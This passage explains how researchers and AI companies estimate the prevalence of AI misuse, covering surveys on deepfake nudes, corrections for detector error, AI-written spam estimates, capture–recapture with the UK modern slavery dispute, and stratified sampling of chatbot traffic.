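A probability sample avoids part of the problem by choosing households at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* used two existing panels, run by RAND and Ipsos, that recruit this way, so the method is feasible for research on young people and AI. Probability sampling costs more and takes longer than an opt-in survey, and parents can still refuse. If only 11% of parents agree, a random sample could be badly skewed too.

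### Cases that victims miss, forget or misdate

Surveys can reach victims who told nobody, but they miss people who don't know they are victims. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multi-country study, warns that its rates may be too low for this reason and because some victims deliberately keep quiet. Interviewing more people can't reveal abuse that the victims don't know about. Only the person who made a secret image knows about it, so asking offenders how many people they targeted is the best available check.

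Surveys also miss cases when respondents don't know the words in the questions. Internet Matters' *The new face of digital abuse* (2024) reports that 61% of children in a June 2024 UK survey said they didn't know or understand the term "deepfake". Thorn reduced this problem by explaining the term and mentioning nudify and face-swapping apps before asking about deepfakes.

People tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, so when a survey asks about "the past year", they may include something from 18 months ago. The National Crime Victimization Survey interviews the same households every six months and compares their answers with those from the previous interview to avoid counting the same crime twice. This takes years and a very large budget. Asking whether something has *ever* happened avoids the need to date events but doesn't give a rate of new cases.

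Researchers in San Jose, California, tested in the early 1970s how many known crimes a survey would pick up. They chose victims from police files, and interviewers asked them about crime without mentioning the files. About 90% of burglary victims told the interviewer about the burglary, but only about half of assault victims mentioned the assault. When the offender was a relative, only about one victim in five mentioned the crime. Surveys may likewise miss many fake nudes made by a boyfriend or friend. A takedown service for adults could run a similar test by inviting people who had used it to take a general survey.

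### People who admit to it

In the ten-country study, 1.8% of adults admitted making, posting or threatening to post deepfake pornography, and 1.0% admitted making it. Among American teens, Thorn found that 2% had made deepfake nudes of someone else.

Common Sense Media's estimate that 8% of teens had made AI sexual content differs from Thorn's, although both used the same research firm and surveyed in nearly the same weeks. Wording probably explains most of the difference. Thorn asked about nudes of real people other than the respondent, while Common Sense Media also included suggestive clothing, fictional characters and pictures of oneself. Of the teens who had made such content or knew someone who had, 51% said it showed fictional people. The 8% is a reasonable estimate of the share of teens who have made AI sexual content of some kind, but not of the share who have abused someone.

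Researchers also can't infer the number of victims from the number of offenders. In one case that Common Sense Media describes, male students at a New Jersey high school made fake nudes of more than 30 girls.

People have good reasons to deny an offence. In Fowler's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, Supreet Mann, the lead researcher on the Common Sense Media survey, says teens' reluctance to admit such behaviour may have made the figures too low. Joke answers push the figures up, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

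More privacy is one remedy. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, people answer questions about domestic abuse on a device instead of telling the interviewer. This has produced rates about five times as high as the face-to-face questions. Online surveys already offer this privacy, unless someone else is in the room. In Steel's survey, 20% of the teens had a parent present.

A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers. They randomly split the sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have a pet", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I have used AI to make a nude image of someone I know". If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 1.98, the difference of 0.08 suggests that 8% have done it.

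The cost is a great loss of precision, because the harmless statements add noise. If the answers typically vary by about one item (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(1/*n* + 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of people in each group. With 1,000 in each, this is about 9 percentage points. For an offence that 2% have committed, the result could easily come out at −5% or 10%. Getting the margin down to one point would take about 77,000 people per group. A direct question to 2,000 people has a margin of only 0.6 points at a rate of 2%, although it does nothing about lying. List experiments are therefore suited to behaviour that is both common and embarrassing, and making deepfake nudes appears to be too rare.

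### People who know someone

If a school of 1,000 pupils has 5 victims, and a different group of 30 classmates knows about each one, then 150 pupils (15%) can truthfully say that they know someone it happened to, although only 0.5% are victims. If the head teacher then discusses one of the cases in assembly, the 15% could rise to 100% without any new victims.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a US nonprofit, surveyed teachers, parents and 1,316 students about deepfakes in the previous school year. It asked students whether they had "heard about" deepfakes of someone associated with their school, which could include a teacher, a coach or another student's parent. Of the students, 40% had heard of a deepfake of any kind, and 15% had heard of a sexual one, the latter figure according to Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024).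 The 15% figure matches the invented school above, so it could fit a victim rate of half a percent, or a much lower one if rumours spread further.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's next report, *Hand in hand*, put the share at 12% in 2025, as quoted by Common Sense Media. With about 1,000 students in the newer sample, the margin of error on the change is close to 3 points, so the apparent fall may be due to chance.

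In Thorn's 2024 survey, about 1 in 8 respondents said they personally knew someone who had been a target, and 1 in 17 said they had been one themselves. That ratio of about 2 to 1 is far below the 30 to 1 in the example. The ratio could be low because many victims tell almost nobody, and because victims at the same school share many of the same friends. False "yes" answers could also lower it, since an extra percentage point raises a figure of 6% proportionally more than one of 12%.

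People who decline to answer add further uncertainty. In an earlier Thorn survey, about 11% of minors said that classmates or friends had used AI to make nudes of other children, and 80% said no. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reported this as at least 1 in 9 and as many as 1 in 5, depending on what those who didn't answer would have said. Even the lower figure is accurate only if the students who said yes were right about their peers.

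The network scale-up method, which epidemiologists developed for hidden populations, makes better use of such questions. Researchers ask respondents how many people they know and how many of those are victims. If each of the 1,000 pupils knows 60 others, they have 60,000 acquaintances between them, counting repeats. They would report 150 of these as victims, which gives 0.25%. That is half the true rate, because only 30 of each victim's 60 acquaintances know what happened, but it is far closer than 15%. The method requires respondents to estimate how many people they know and researchers to find out how widely victims' stories spread.

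### People who say they have seen one

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported in *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) that 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake in the previous six months. Only about one in ten were confident they could spot one.

That lack of confidence seems justified. In a 2026 test by the consumer group Which?, seven in ten of 514 adults made at least one mistake when sorting real videos from fake ones, according to The Independent's *Warning issued over deepfake ads* (2026). Hello Rayo's *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the ‘mercy of scammers’* reported that experts at Kingston University also made mistakes, and that half of the respondents who use social media believed they saw deepfake videos at least once a day. Some people who say they have seen a deepfake may have seen a real video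 that looked odd, and some who say they haven't may have been fooled. The 43% therefore measures what people believe they have seen. It also includes harmless fakes, so it can't be used to estimate exposure to misuse.

A later release, Ofcom's *Four in 10 UK adults encounter misinformation*, gives a similar percentage for a shorter period of four weeks. It can't be used to update the 43%, because it counts anyone who encountered "misinformation or deepfake content".

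Ofcom's follow-up questions come closer to measuring abuse, but each one covers fewer people. Among adults who said they had seen a deepfake, 14% said they had seen a sexual one, and 6% of those said it showed themselves, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2024). Since 43% of adults said they had seen a deepfake, this works out to about 0.4% of all adults, or about seven people in a poll of 2,000. Turner's *Deepfakes’ Prevalence and Harm Unveiled in Startling Ofcom Report* gives the 14% as a share of all respondents aged 16 and over, which would raise the result to about 0.8%.

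### From a percentage to a national total

Researchers estimate the number of victims in a country by multiplying the share of respondents who said yes by the population. UNICEF used this method to estimate that there were at least 1.2 million child victims in a year. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children in each of 11 countries (listed by Arab News), which range from Brazil and Pakistan to Montenegro. UNICEF then applied each country's rate to UN population figures and estimates of how many children use the internet. UNICEF's statement said that 1.2 million children "disclosed" the abuse, but only about 11,000 children took part in the surveys. Even at a rate of 4% in every country, about 440 of them would have said yes.

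The rate of 1 in 25 applies only to some of the 11 countries, although Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) presents it as the rate for children in general. For 1.2 million to be 1 in 25 across all 11, those countries could have only 30 million internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in total, but Brazil and Mexico alone have roughly 30 million people of that age.

A small change in the estimated rate can change the estimated number of victims substantially. In a country with 10 million internet-using children, each percentage point represents 100,000 victims. A rate of 4% from 1,000 interviews gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, but its margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the true number could be anywhere from 280,000 to 520,000. Household surveys that interview several children in the same neighbourhood usually have wider margins of error.

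The US has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so one percentage point is about 210,000 teenagers. Thorn's 4% would mean about 840,000 victims. Thorn rounds to whole percentages, and rounding alone could move that total by up to 105,000 in either direction. Steel's 36% would mean about 7.6 million.

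## Correcting for detector error and combining sources

An analyst who knows how often a detector errs can work back from the share of items it flags to the share that really are misuse. The flagged share is a mixture of true and false flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does step by step, gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

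true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of messages. The formula gives an estimated prevalence of 0.02 ÷ 0.87, or 2.3%. If 23 of 1,000 messages are misuse, the detector catches about 21 of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 977, or about 29. The total is 50 flags, which matches the observed 5%.

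More than half of those flags are false, so the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the 97% comes from a test in which the detector flagged 15 of 500 innocent messages, the real false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.9% (a 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the usual formula). The true share of misuse could then be between 0.1% and 3.6%, even if the other two inputs are exactly right. Testing 5,000 innocent messages would narrow that range to 1.7–2.8%.

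Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less here. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 95% only lowers the estimate from 2.4% to 2.2%. When misuse is rare, people checking a detector should therefore spend most of their time on items that don't involve misuse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected share and a way to divide the checking between items that involve misuse and items that don't.

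### When the correction fails

If the flagged share is lower than the measured false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) got negative values when checking whether AI models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the AI judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero. The researchers sensibly kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

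Other researchers replace negative values with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a test, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Such a zero means that false alarms could explain all the flags, but real cases may still exist. The researchers also included the uncertainty about both error rates in their confidence intervals by redrawing those rates at random in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions, a step that many published corrections omit.

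Correction also works poorly when a detector misses most cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that looked for defects in customer-service agents' work caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the true share from that. Had it flagged 10%, the true share could have been anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. An AI company with a weak detector could likewise report almost no misuse while having a great deal of it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

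Analysts can sometimes avoid specificity altogether. If people review a random sample of the flags, they learn the positive predictive value directly, and

true share = flagged share × positive predictive value ÷ sensitivity

In the first example, about 41% of the flags are correct, and 5% × 41% ÷ 90% again gives 2.3%. The reviewers measure false alarms on the same material they want to describe. Sensitivity is still hard to estimate, because that requires finding cases the detector missed.

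### Error rates on new material

A detector's error rates apply only to the kind of material it was tested on. Suppose the detector with 97% specificity was tested on office emails, and an analyst then runs it on forum posts, where its specificity is 94%. If 2.3% of the posts are misuse, it will flag 7.9% of them. An analyst who corrects for error using the 97% figure will estimate that 5.7% of the posts are misuse, more than double the true share.

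Error rates also change as new AI models come into use. Say 40% of scam messages are AI-written in both of two years. In the first year the detector catches 90% of these, but then scammers switch to a newer model, and it catches only 60%. An analyst who doesn't update the sensitivity will report a fall from 40% to 26%, which readers could easily mistake for a real decline.

Error rates may vary even within one dataset. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the most widely seen items may be the hardest to label. In that case, a platform estimating the share of *views* that went to violating content would correct by the wrong amount if it measured its error rates on a convenient set of ordinary posts.

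### How much spam AI writes

The most useful detector-based estimate of misuse concerns email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or an AI wrote a particular email, but almost no spammers used AI to write before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a detector that flags an older email is almost certainly wrong. The researchers therefore used the older emails to measure specificity (how well the detector avoids false alarms) on real spam instead of on essays or news articles. To measure sensitivity, they generated a varied set of AI-written emails.

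All three of their detection methods showed a steady rise in AI-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise method, they estimated that by April 2025 AI had written at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

Criminals' AI-written emails may be harder to recognise than the researchers' own, which would make the estimates too low. The false alarm rate may also have risen since 2022, if people have started to write more like chatbots. The table shows the published figures corrected for hypothetical error rates, assuming that each figure is the uncorrected share a detector flagged.

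| False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Spam (51% flagged) | Business email compromise (14% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 51% | 14% |
| 5% | 100% | 48% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 46% | 4% |
| 1% | 80% | 63% | 16% |
| 0% | 70% | 73% | 20% |

In every row, the estimated share of this spam written by AI is about half or more. The estimate for business email compromise varies fivefold across the rows, so it should always appear with the detector's error rates.

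Neither figure is a share of attackers. Barracuda's account of the study, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), describes spammers apparently using AI to reword the same email. If spammers who use AI send three times as many emails as the rest, 51% of spam could come from 26% of spammers. The account also says that AI probably wrote most of the email in "the average junk/spam folder", which goes beyond the evidence. The data cover only email that one company caught, mostly for recipients in countries where English is widely spoken.

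An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), overstates the result further, putting the AI-generated share at over half of "all spam and malicious emails". The combined share for the study's two categories would be less than half if business email compromise made up more than about 3% of the total.

### Estimating a whole collection at once

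Researchers can also estimate the AI share of a collection without classifying individual documents. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at AI conferences because detectors that judge documents one by one are unstable. They had a language model write reviews using the instructions given to human reviewers. They then compared how often words appear in the human and AI reviews, and calculated which mixture of the two best matched the words in new reviews. After testing the method on mixtures with known AI shares, they estimated that AI had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in the conference reviews.

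As a simplified example using one word, suppose "meticulous" appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new collection. The 2% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, so the estimated AI share is 25%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same answer if we treat the word as a very poor detector, with 5% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The real method is far more precise because it combines many words, but it also assumes that error rates stay the same. If people pick up the word from chatbots and begin using it in 1.5% of their own sentences, the same 2% corresponds to a true AI share of only 14%.

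Later studies have applied the method to other kinds of text. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applied word frequencies from computer science abstracts to papers and peer reviews, although reviews are a different kind of text from abstracts. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to abstracts of US research grants, using GPT-3.5 to create the AI-written examples. Proposals written with newer models may have different word frequencies.

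A simple check is to run the method on text written before chatbots, where the estimate should be close to zero. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) does this with scientific publications from 2021. It also compares word frequencies pooled across all authors with separate ones for each country and field, since a phrase that suggests AI in one group may be ordinary in another. Studies that apply the method to phishing or propaganda should also test it on examples from before chatbots.

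### Estimating cases that no list contains

These corrections apply to material that someone has collected. To estimate how many cases nobody has recorded, researchers can use capture–recapture, which compares lists from different organisations. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a hotline knows of 400 victims of fake nudes and a takedown service knows of 300, with 60 people on both lists. The hotline has therefore found 20% of the takedown service's cases. If it has found 20% of *all* cases, the total is 400 ÷ 0.2, or 2,000. The general formula is

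total = first list × second list ÷ number on both

The two lists together contain 640 different people, which leaves 1,360 whom neither organisation knows. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 400 either way.

The estimate requires both organisations to count the same thing over the same period, and their staff to match the records correctly. Being on one list must not change a victim's chance of being on the other. Victims must also be about equally easy to find. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail and the true total is 2,000.

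| What goes wrong | Size of lists | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 and 300 | 60 | 2,000 |
| The hotline refers another 90 of its cases to the takedown service | 400 and 390 | 150 | 1,040 |
| Half of the victims are nine times as easy to find as the rest | 400 and 300 | 98 | 1,220 |
| Staff fail to match 20 of the shared cases | 400 and 300 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 30 people on both lists are satisfied by the hotline and never contact the takedown service | 400 and 270 | 30 | 3,600 |

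Referrals make the estimate too low because they increase the overlap between lists, so the lists appear to cover more of the population than they do. This error is likely with AI misuse because hotlines and takedown services routinely direct people to one another.

Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, prove that the estimate will also be too low in a large population if some people are more likely than others to appear on each of two lists. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of the population, and the formula gives only five-ninths of the true total. With three or more lists, the estimate can be too high or too low.

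Victims who don't know about the images can't be on either list, so the 2,000 doesn't include them. Sources must also share definitions, so matching NCMEC's AI-related cases with a company's would be of little use while companies mean such different things by the "Generative AI" box.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The British government's best-known use of the method shows how much can depend on assumptions that nobody can test. In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014), then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, the interior ministry, estimated the number of potential victims of human trafficking in the UK in 2013. Lists kept by local authorities, charities, the police, other government bodies and the public included 2,744 people, only 221 of whom were on more than one list. He estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000, and the figure became part of the strategy that led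 to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

With five lists, a statistical model can allow for some links between them. Silverman found that being known to a local authority raised a person's chance of being known to charities or the police, probably because of referrals. Cases reported by the public were less likely than others to appear on most of the official lists. Silverman called the findings tentative because the model's assumptions were plausible but hard to verify.

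Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, made two main objections. The first was that the range was too narrow. The model included a link between two lists only if the data gave clear evidence for it, and the range was then calculated without accounting for the uncertainty in that choice. They simulated 10,000 datasets with a known answer, and supposedly 95% ranges calculated this way contained that answer only 39% of the time. Keeping all the links between pairs of lists widened the range to about 6,200 to 20,800.

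The second objection was that Silverman's model assumed there were no links among three lists, and the data were too sparse to test this. When Whitehead and colleagues allowed such links and chose among them with another standard procedure, the estimate dropped to about 5,600, with a range of 4,400 to 7,500 that doesn't overlap the official one. Including every possible link among two or three lists gave a range of 2,751 to 64,373.

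Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the approach in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*, and the critics published a reply. Silverman himself conceded part of the critics' point in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*. He acknowledged that a few of the possible models give quite different totals, and that another fitting procedure might select one of them. Binette and Steorts found that a very slight change to one technical setting raised the upper end of the UK range from 15,000 to 30,000.

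Binette and Steorts also tested the method on cases where they knew the answer, by treating one organisation's list as the whole population. For example, local authorities knew of 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists, and the method had to estimate the 94 from those 40. Across ten tests, four versions of the method gave estimates that were typically 16% to 41% too low. Their 95% intervals contained the true number in 60% to 90% of the tests. Binette and Steorts found these results highly encouraging, but the tests are easier than the real task because everyone in them had already come to some organisation's attention.

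The critics make the stronger case about the published range, but their proposed replacement is less convincing for AI misuse. They suggest tracking the number of known victims. They argue that it will usually rise and fall with the total, and that analysts may know when detection has changed. But detection of AI misuse changes so often, and with so little public explanation, that the known number can be just as misleading.

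*Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review for the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, lists five UK estimates, from 8,300 to 136,000, which differ in both definition and method. Despite the dispute over capture–recapture, the review recommends using it with several lists as the cheapest and least biased option for modern slavery as a whole. It also recommends that the Home Office stop merging repeated referrals of the same person into one record, because this removes the overlaps that the method needs. Hotlines for AI misuse could preserve these overlaps by recording every organisation that reported a case, even when they count the case only once.

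### Bounds instead of a single number

When analysts can't test an assumption, they can calculate the estimate under the most extreme values that seem reasonable and publish both results. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 abusive images and judge 200 to be AI-made and 650 to be photographs, but can't decide about 150. The AI share is between 20% and 35%. Leaving out the undecided images gives 23.5%, which looks more precise but assumes that AI-made images are no harder to judge than photographs, and that becomes less plausible as fakes improve.

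The same approach works for a detector whose error rates are only roughly known. If it flags 5% of messages, catches between 70% and 95% of misuse, and has a false alarm rate between 1% and 4%, the true share of misuse is between 1.1% and 5.8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate estimator for cases where researchers will assume only limits on a judge's errors.

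For two overlapping lists, the unknown quantity is the strength of the link between them. Analysts can express it as an odds ratio: how many times higher the odds of being on the second list are for people on the first list than for everyone else. Then

people on neither list = odds ratio × only on first × only on second ÷ on both

In the example of 2,000 victims, 340 are only on the hotline's list and 240 are only on the takedown service's. If the odds ratio is 1, meaning that being on one list is unrelated to being on the other, 1,360 victims are on neither list. If referrals and differences in visibility could push the ratio as high as 3, up to 4,080 victims could be on neither list, so the total is between 2,000 and 4,720. Readers who think the ratio could be higher can use their own value.

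Wide bounds show which measurement would help most, though they can look like a failure to answer the question and journalists will probably prefer a single number. In the detector example, learning that the false alarm rate is exactly 1% would raise the lower bound from 1.1% to 4.3%, while learning that sensitivity is exactly 95% would leave the lower bound at 1.1% and reduce the upper bound only to 4.3%.

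### Testing whether a rise is real

A rising series is better evidence of rising misuse if it passes four checks:

1. **The definition stayed the same.** The organisation counted the same acts in the same unit throughout.
2. **The effort stayed the same.** It searched equally hard with the same tools. If it has a better detector now, it can run that detector on stored material from earlier years.
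3. **A second, independent source also rose.** Its errors should have different causes. Two news stories about one company's report count as one source.
4. **A comparison series that AI shouldn't affect rose less.** It should come through the same reporting channel, so that publicity or a new form would affect both.

Suppose a hotline's reports of AI-made nudes rise 2.5-fold in a year, from 400 to 1,000, while reports of leaked genuine photographs double from 500 to 1,000. If publicity affected both equally and genuine leaks didn't become more common, AI-made cases increased by 25% (2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25), instead of the apparent 150%. A clean comparison is difficult to find because AI can affect the comparison series too. Some offenders may switch from leaking photographs to faking them, and some victims will report a fake as a leak.

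The study of Barracuda's emails does well on these checks. Hao and colleagues applied the same detectors to the whole period, so the emails from before ChatGPT show how often those detectors flag emails when almost none are AI-generated. Agreement among the three detectors is weaker support than a second source would be, because Hao and colleagues ran all three on the same emails.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) gives the share of malware detections written or assisted by language models as 2% in 2021, 5% in 2022, 15% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and a projected 50% in 2025. The first figure would mean about 1.7 million pieces of AI-assisted malware in the year before ChatGPT was released, when the number should have been close to zero. Each year's number of AI-assisted cases is also exactly a round percentage of the total, which suggests that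 someone estimated the percentages instead of counting cases. The series is therefore not evidence of a rise, although AI-assisted malware has very probably become more common since 2021.

The evidence on AI-generated child sexual abuse images falls in between. Both the Internet Watch Foundation's count of these images and the number of children reporting suspected fakes to Report Remove passed their 2025 totals before the end of 2026. Analysts searching forums and children reporting their own images make different mistakes, so the agreement is some evidence of a real increase. But greater public awareness could have raised both numbers. The number of children who asked Report Remove for help with genuine photographs over the same months would be a good comparison.

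## How an AI company can measure misuse on its own service

People who run hotlines and crawls have to guess how much misuse they haven't seen. An AI company receives every request made to its service, so it can draw a random sample of its traffic and calculate a rate with a known denominator, which totals of banned accounts can't provide. The measurement has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, in enough detail that two reviewers would usually agree about the same conversation.
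2. Choose the unit: message, conversation or account.
3. Draw a random sample of all traffic in a stated period, including traffic that no detector has flagged.
4. Have trained reviewers label the sample, or use an AI model whose error rates the company has measured on similar conversations.
5. Publish the rate with its confidence interval, the definition, and the share of traffic that the sample could reach.

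The company has to decide whether refused requests count as misuse. A user who asks for malware and is refused has attempted misuse but gained nothing. Ideally, the company would publish both the rate of attempts, which reflects what users want to do, and the rate of attempts that the model answered, which shows how often the safeguards failed.

The choice of unit matters as much here as it does when comparing scams with scam checks. Suppose that in one week 10 million accounts have 100 million conversations containing a billion messages, and 8,000 of those accounts are used to break the rules.

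| Unit | Violating | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 200,000 | 1 billion | 0.02% |
| Conversation | 40,000 | 100 million | 0.04% |
| Account | 8,000 | 10 million | 0.08% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these. Single messages are usually too small a unit because signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", as OpenAI wrote in May 2026 about detecting users who might harm themselves or others. Accounts are closer to people, but one reseller can hold thousands of them, and the share of accounts that break the rules depends on the period measured. If the same 8,000 accounts break the rules every week, the rate over four weeks is still 0.08%, but if different accounts do so each week, it is 0.32%. Conversations are probably the most practical unit for sampling because a reviewer can read a whole one.

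### Sampling rare misuse

When misuse is rare, reviewers of a simple random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations. If 0.04% of conversations were violations, they would find about four in a sample of 11,000. The 95% confidence interval for the number of violating conversations in the week would run from about 10,000 to 93,000.

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same effort. The company divides its traffic into groups, for example with a classifier, then samples each group separately, scales each result up to the size of its group and adds the results together. If the classifier flags 100,000 of the 100 million conversations, reviewers might read 1,000 of the flagged ones and 10,000 of the rest.

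| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated violations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 30,000 | 27,000–33,000 |
| Not flagged | 99.9 million | 10,000 | 1 | about 10,000 | 250–56,000 |

The estimate is about 40,000 violations, or 0.04% of conversations. Each flagged conversation that reviewers read represents 100 others, but each unflagged one they read represents almost 10,000, so a single violation found in the unflagged group accounts for a quarter of the total. Allowing only for the uncertainty in that group, the total could be from about 30,000 to 86,000.

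Stratifying tripled the lower limit compared with the simple random sample, but barely changed the upper one. The company now knows fairly well how much misuse its classifier catches, but very little about how much it misses. The data are consistent with a classifier that catches 99% of violations or one that catches only 35%.

This can also create false trends. Suppose 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations breaks the rules in every quarter. Reviewers who check a sample of 10,000 would find no violations in 37% of quarters, one in 37%, and two or more in 26%. The published total would be 30,000, 40,000, or at least 50,000 respectively, even though the rate of misuse had not changed.

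The result also depends on the reviewers judging that one conversation correctly. If they wrongly confirm 1 harmless conversation in 10,000, they should expect one hit even when the classifier has missed nothing. Several people should check every hit in the unflagged group. Meta may have two people label the same item, and a third settle disagreements, when it measures how often its enforcement decisions are correct.

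Reading more unflagged conversations would narrow the range. If reviewers read 100,000 and found 10 violations, the interval for that group would shrink to about 4,800–18,400 violations. At two minutes per conversation, this would take around 3,300 hours, or two people working for a year, which a company with 10 million users can afford. Dividing the unflagged group further by classifier score also helps, but it can still leave a wide range. If reviewers read 5,000 of the 98.9 million lowest-scoring conversations and found no violations, that group could still contain around 59,000.

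A cheaper method is to use a slower, more capable AI model to screen a million randomly chosen unflagged conversations. If it selects 2,000 for human review and reviewers confirm 90 as misuse, the estimate for the whole unflagged group is about 9,000 cases, with an interval of 7,200–11,100. But this covers only the misuse that the second model detects. If both models miss the same kinds of request, the interval will be narrow but wrong, so people still need to read some conversations that neither model selected.

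### Facebook's and YouTube's rates

Social platforms have published rates of harmful content based on random samples for years. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) describes sending a sample of content views to reviewers who cover different languages and regions. Facebook estimated that 0.10% to 0.11% of views from July to September 2020 contained hate speech. If that range is a 95% confidence interval, a simple random sample would have needed at least 400,000 labels.

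Facebook (2019) counts views instead of posts because content does harm by being seen, and some posts get far more views than others. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, also counts views and publishes a daily rate with 95% confidence intervals, which is feasible because AI does part of the labelling. Views are a poor unit for a chatbot, though, because a scammer may be the only person who sees a script in the chat window and may then send it to thousands of phones.

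A rate based on views can also fall without any drop in abuse. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Facebook vice-president Rosen (2021) put hate speech at about 0.05% of views, down by nearly half in three quarters. Rosen credited technology that finds hate speech for removal and also limits how widely content spreads. If Facebook showed every hateful post to half as many people, readers would benefit and the rate would halve, but users would be posting just as much hate speech.

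YouTube has a similar measure, the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, reviewers judge a sample of views, and the rate is the share that went to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. An AI company that also excluded spam would leave out one of the most common uses of AI by criminals.

When YouTube launched the rate, the NZ Herald pointed out that it depends on YouTube's own rulings, so the company could lower it by judging fewer videos to be violations. Stricter rules can also raise it. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that tighter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly increased the rate. Anyone comparing the quarters before and after would see an increase caused by the rule change.

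Both companies have brought in outsiders to examine their methods:

- **Academics, 2019.** Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reports that an academic group found the method sound and compared it to crime statistics. The group also wanted counterparts to other police figures, such as how many people were victims and how many committed offences.
- **Arnold Barnett, 2021.** Google commissioned and paid for the review by Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed summary data, according to the consultancy Analysis Group (2021). He called the method "thoroughly sensible". Analysis Group does not mention any independent relabelling of videos.
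- **EY, 2022.** The accounting firm assessed Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) limits the exercise to the company's internal controls and calculations, under the policies in force that quarter. The scope that Meta (2022) sets out runs from the collection of data to the reporting of trends.

These reviews are good evidence that the sampling and arithmetic were reasonable, but much weaker evidence that an outsider would have defined hate speech or labelled the same content in the same way. Errors can also appear later. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* describes a bug, fixed in May 2024, that had let a small amount of irrelevant data into the samples, although Meta found that it made no significant difference.

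### Clio and its error checks

Anthropic has built a tool that could help with the unflagged traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Analysts can then see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, processing all 100 million in the example would cost about $49,000, which a large company could afford.

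The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A 6% error rate matters little for web and app development, which made up more than 10% of real conversations. But if a category makes up only 0.04% of conversations, harmless ones placed there by mistake could easily outnumber the real cases.

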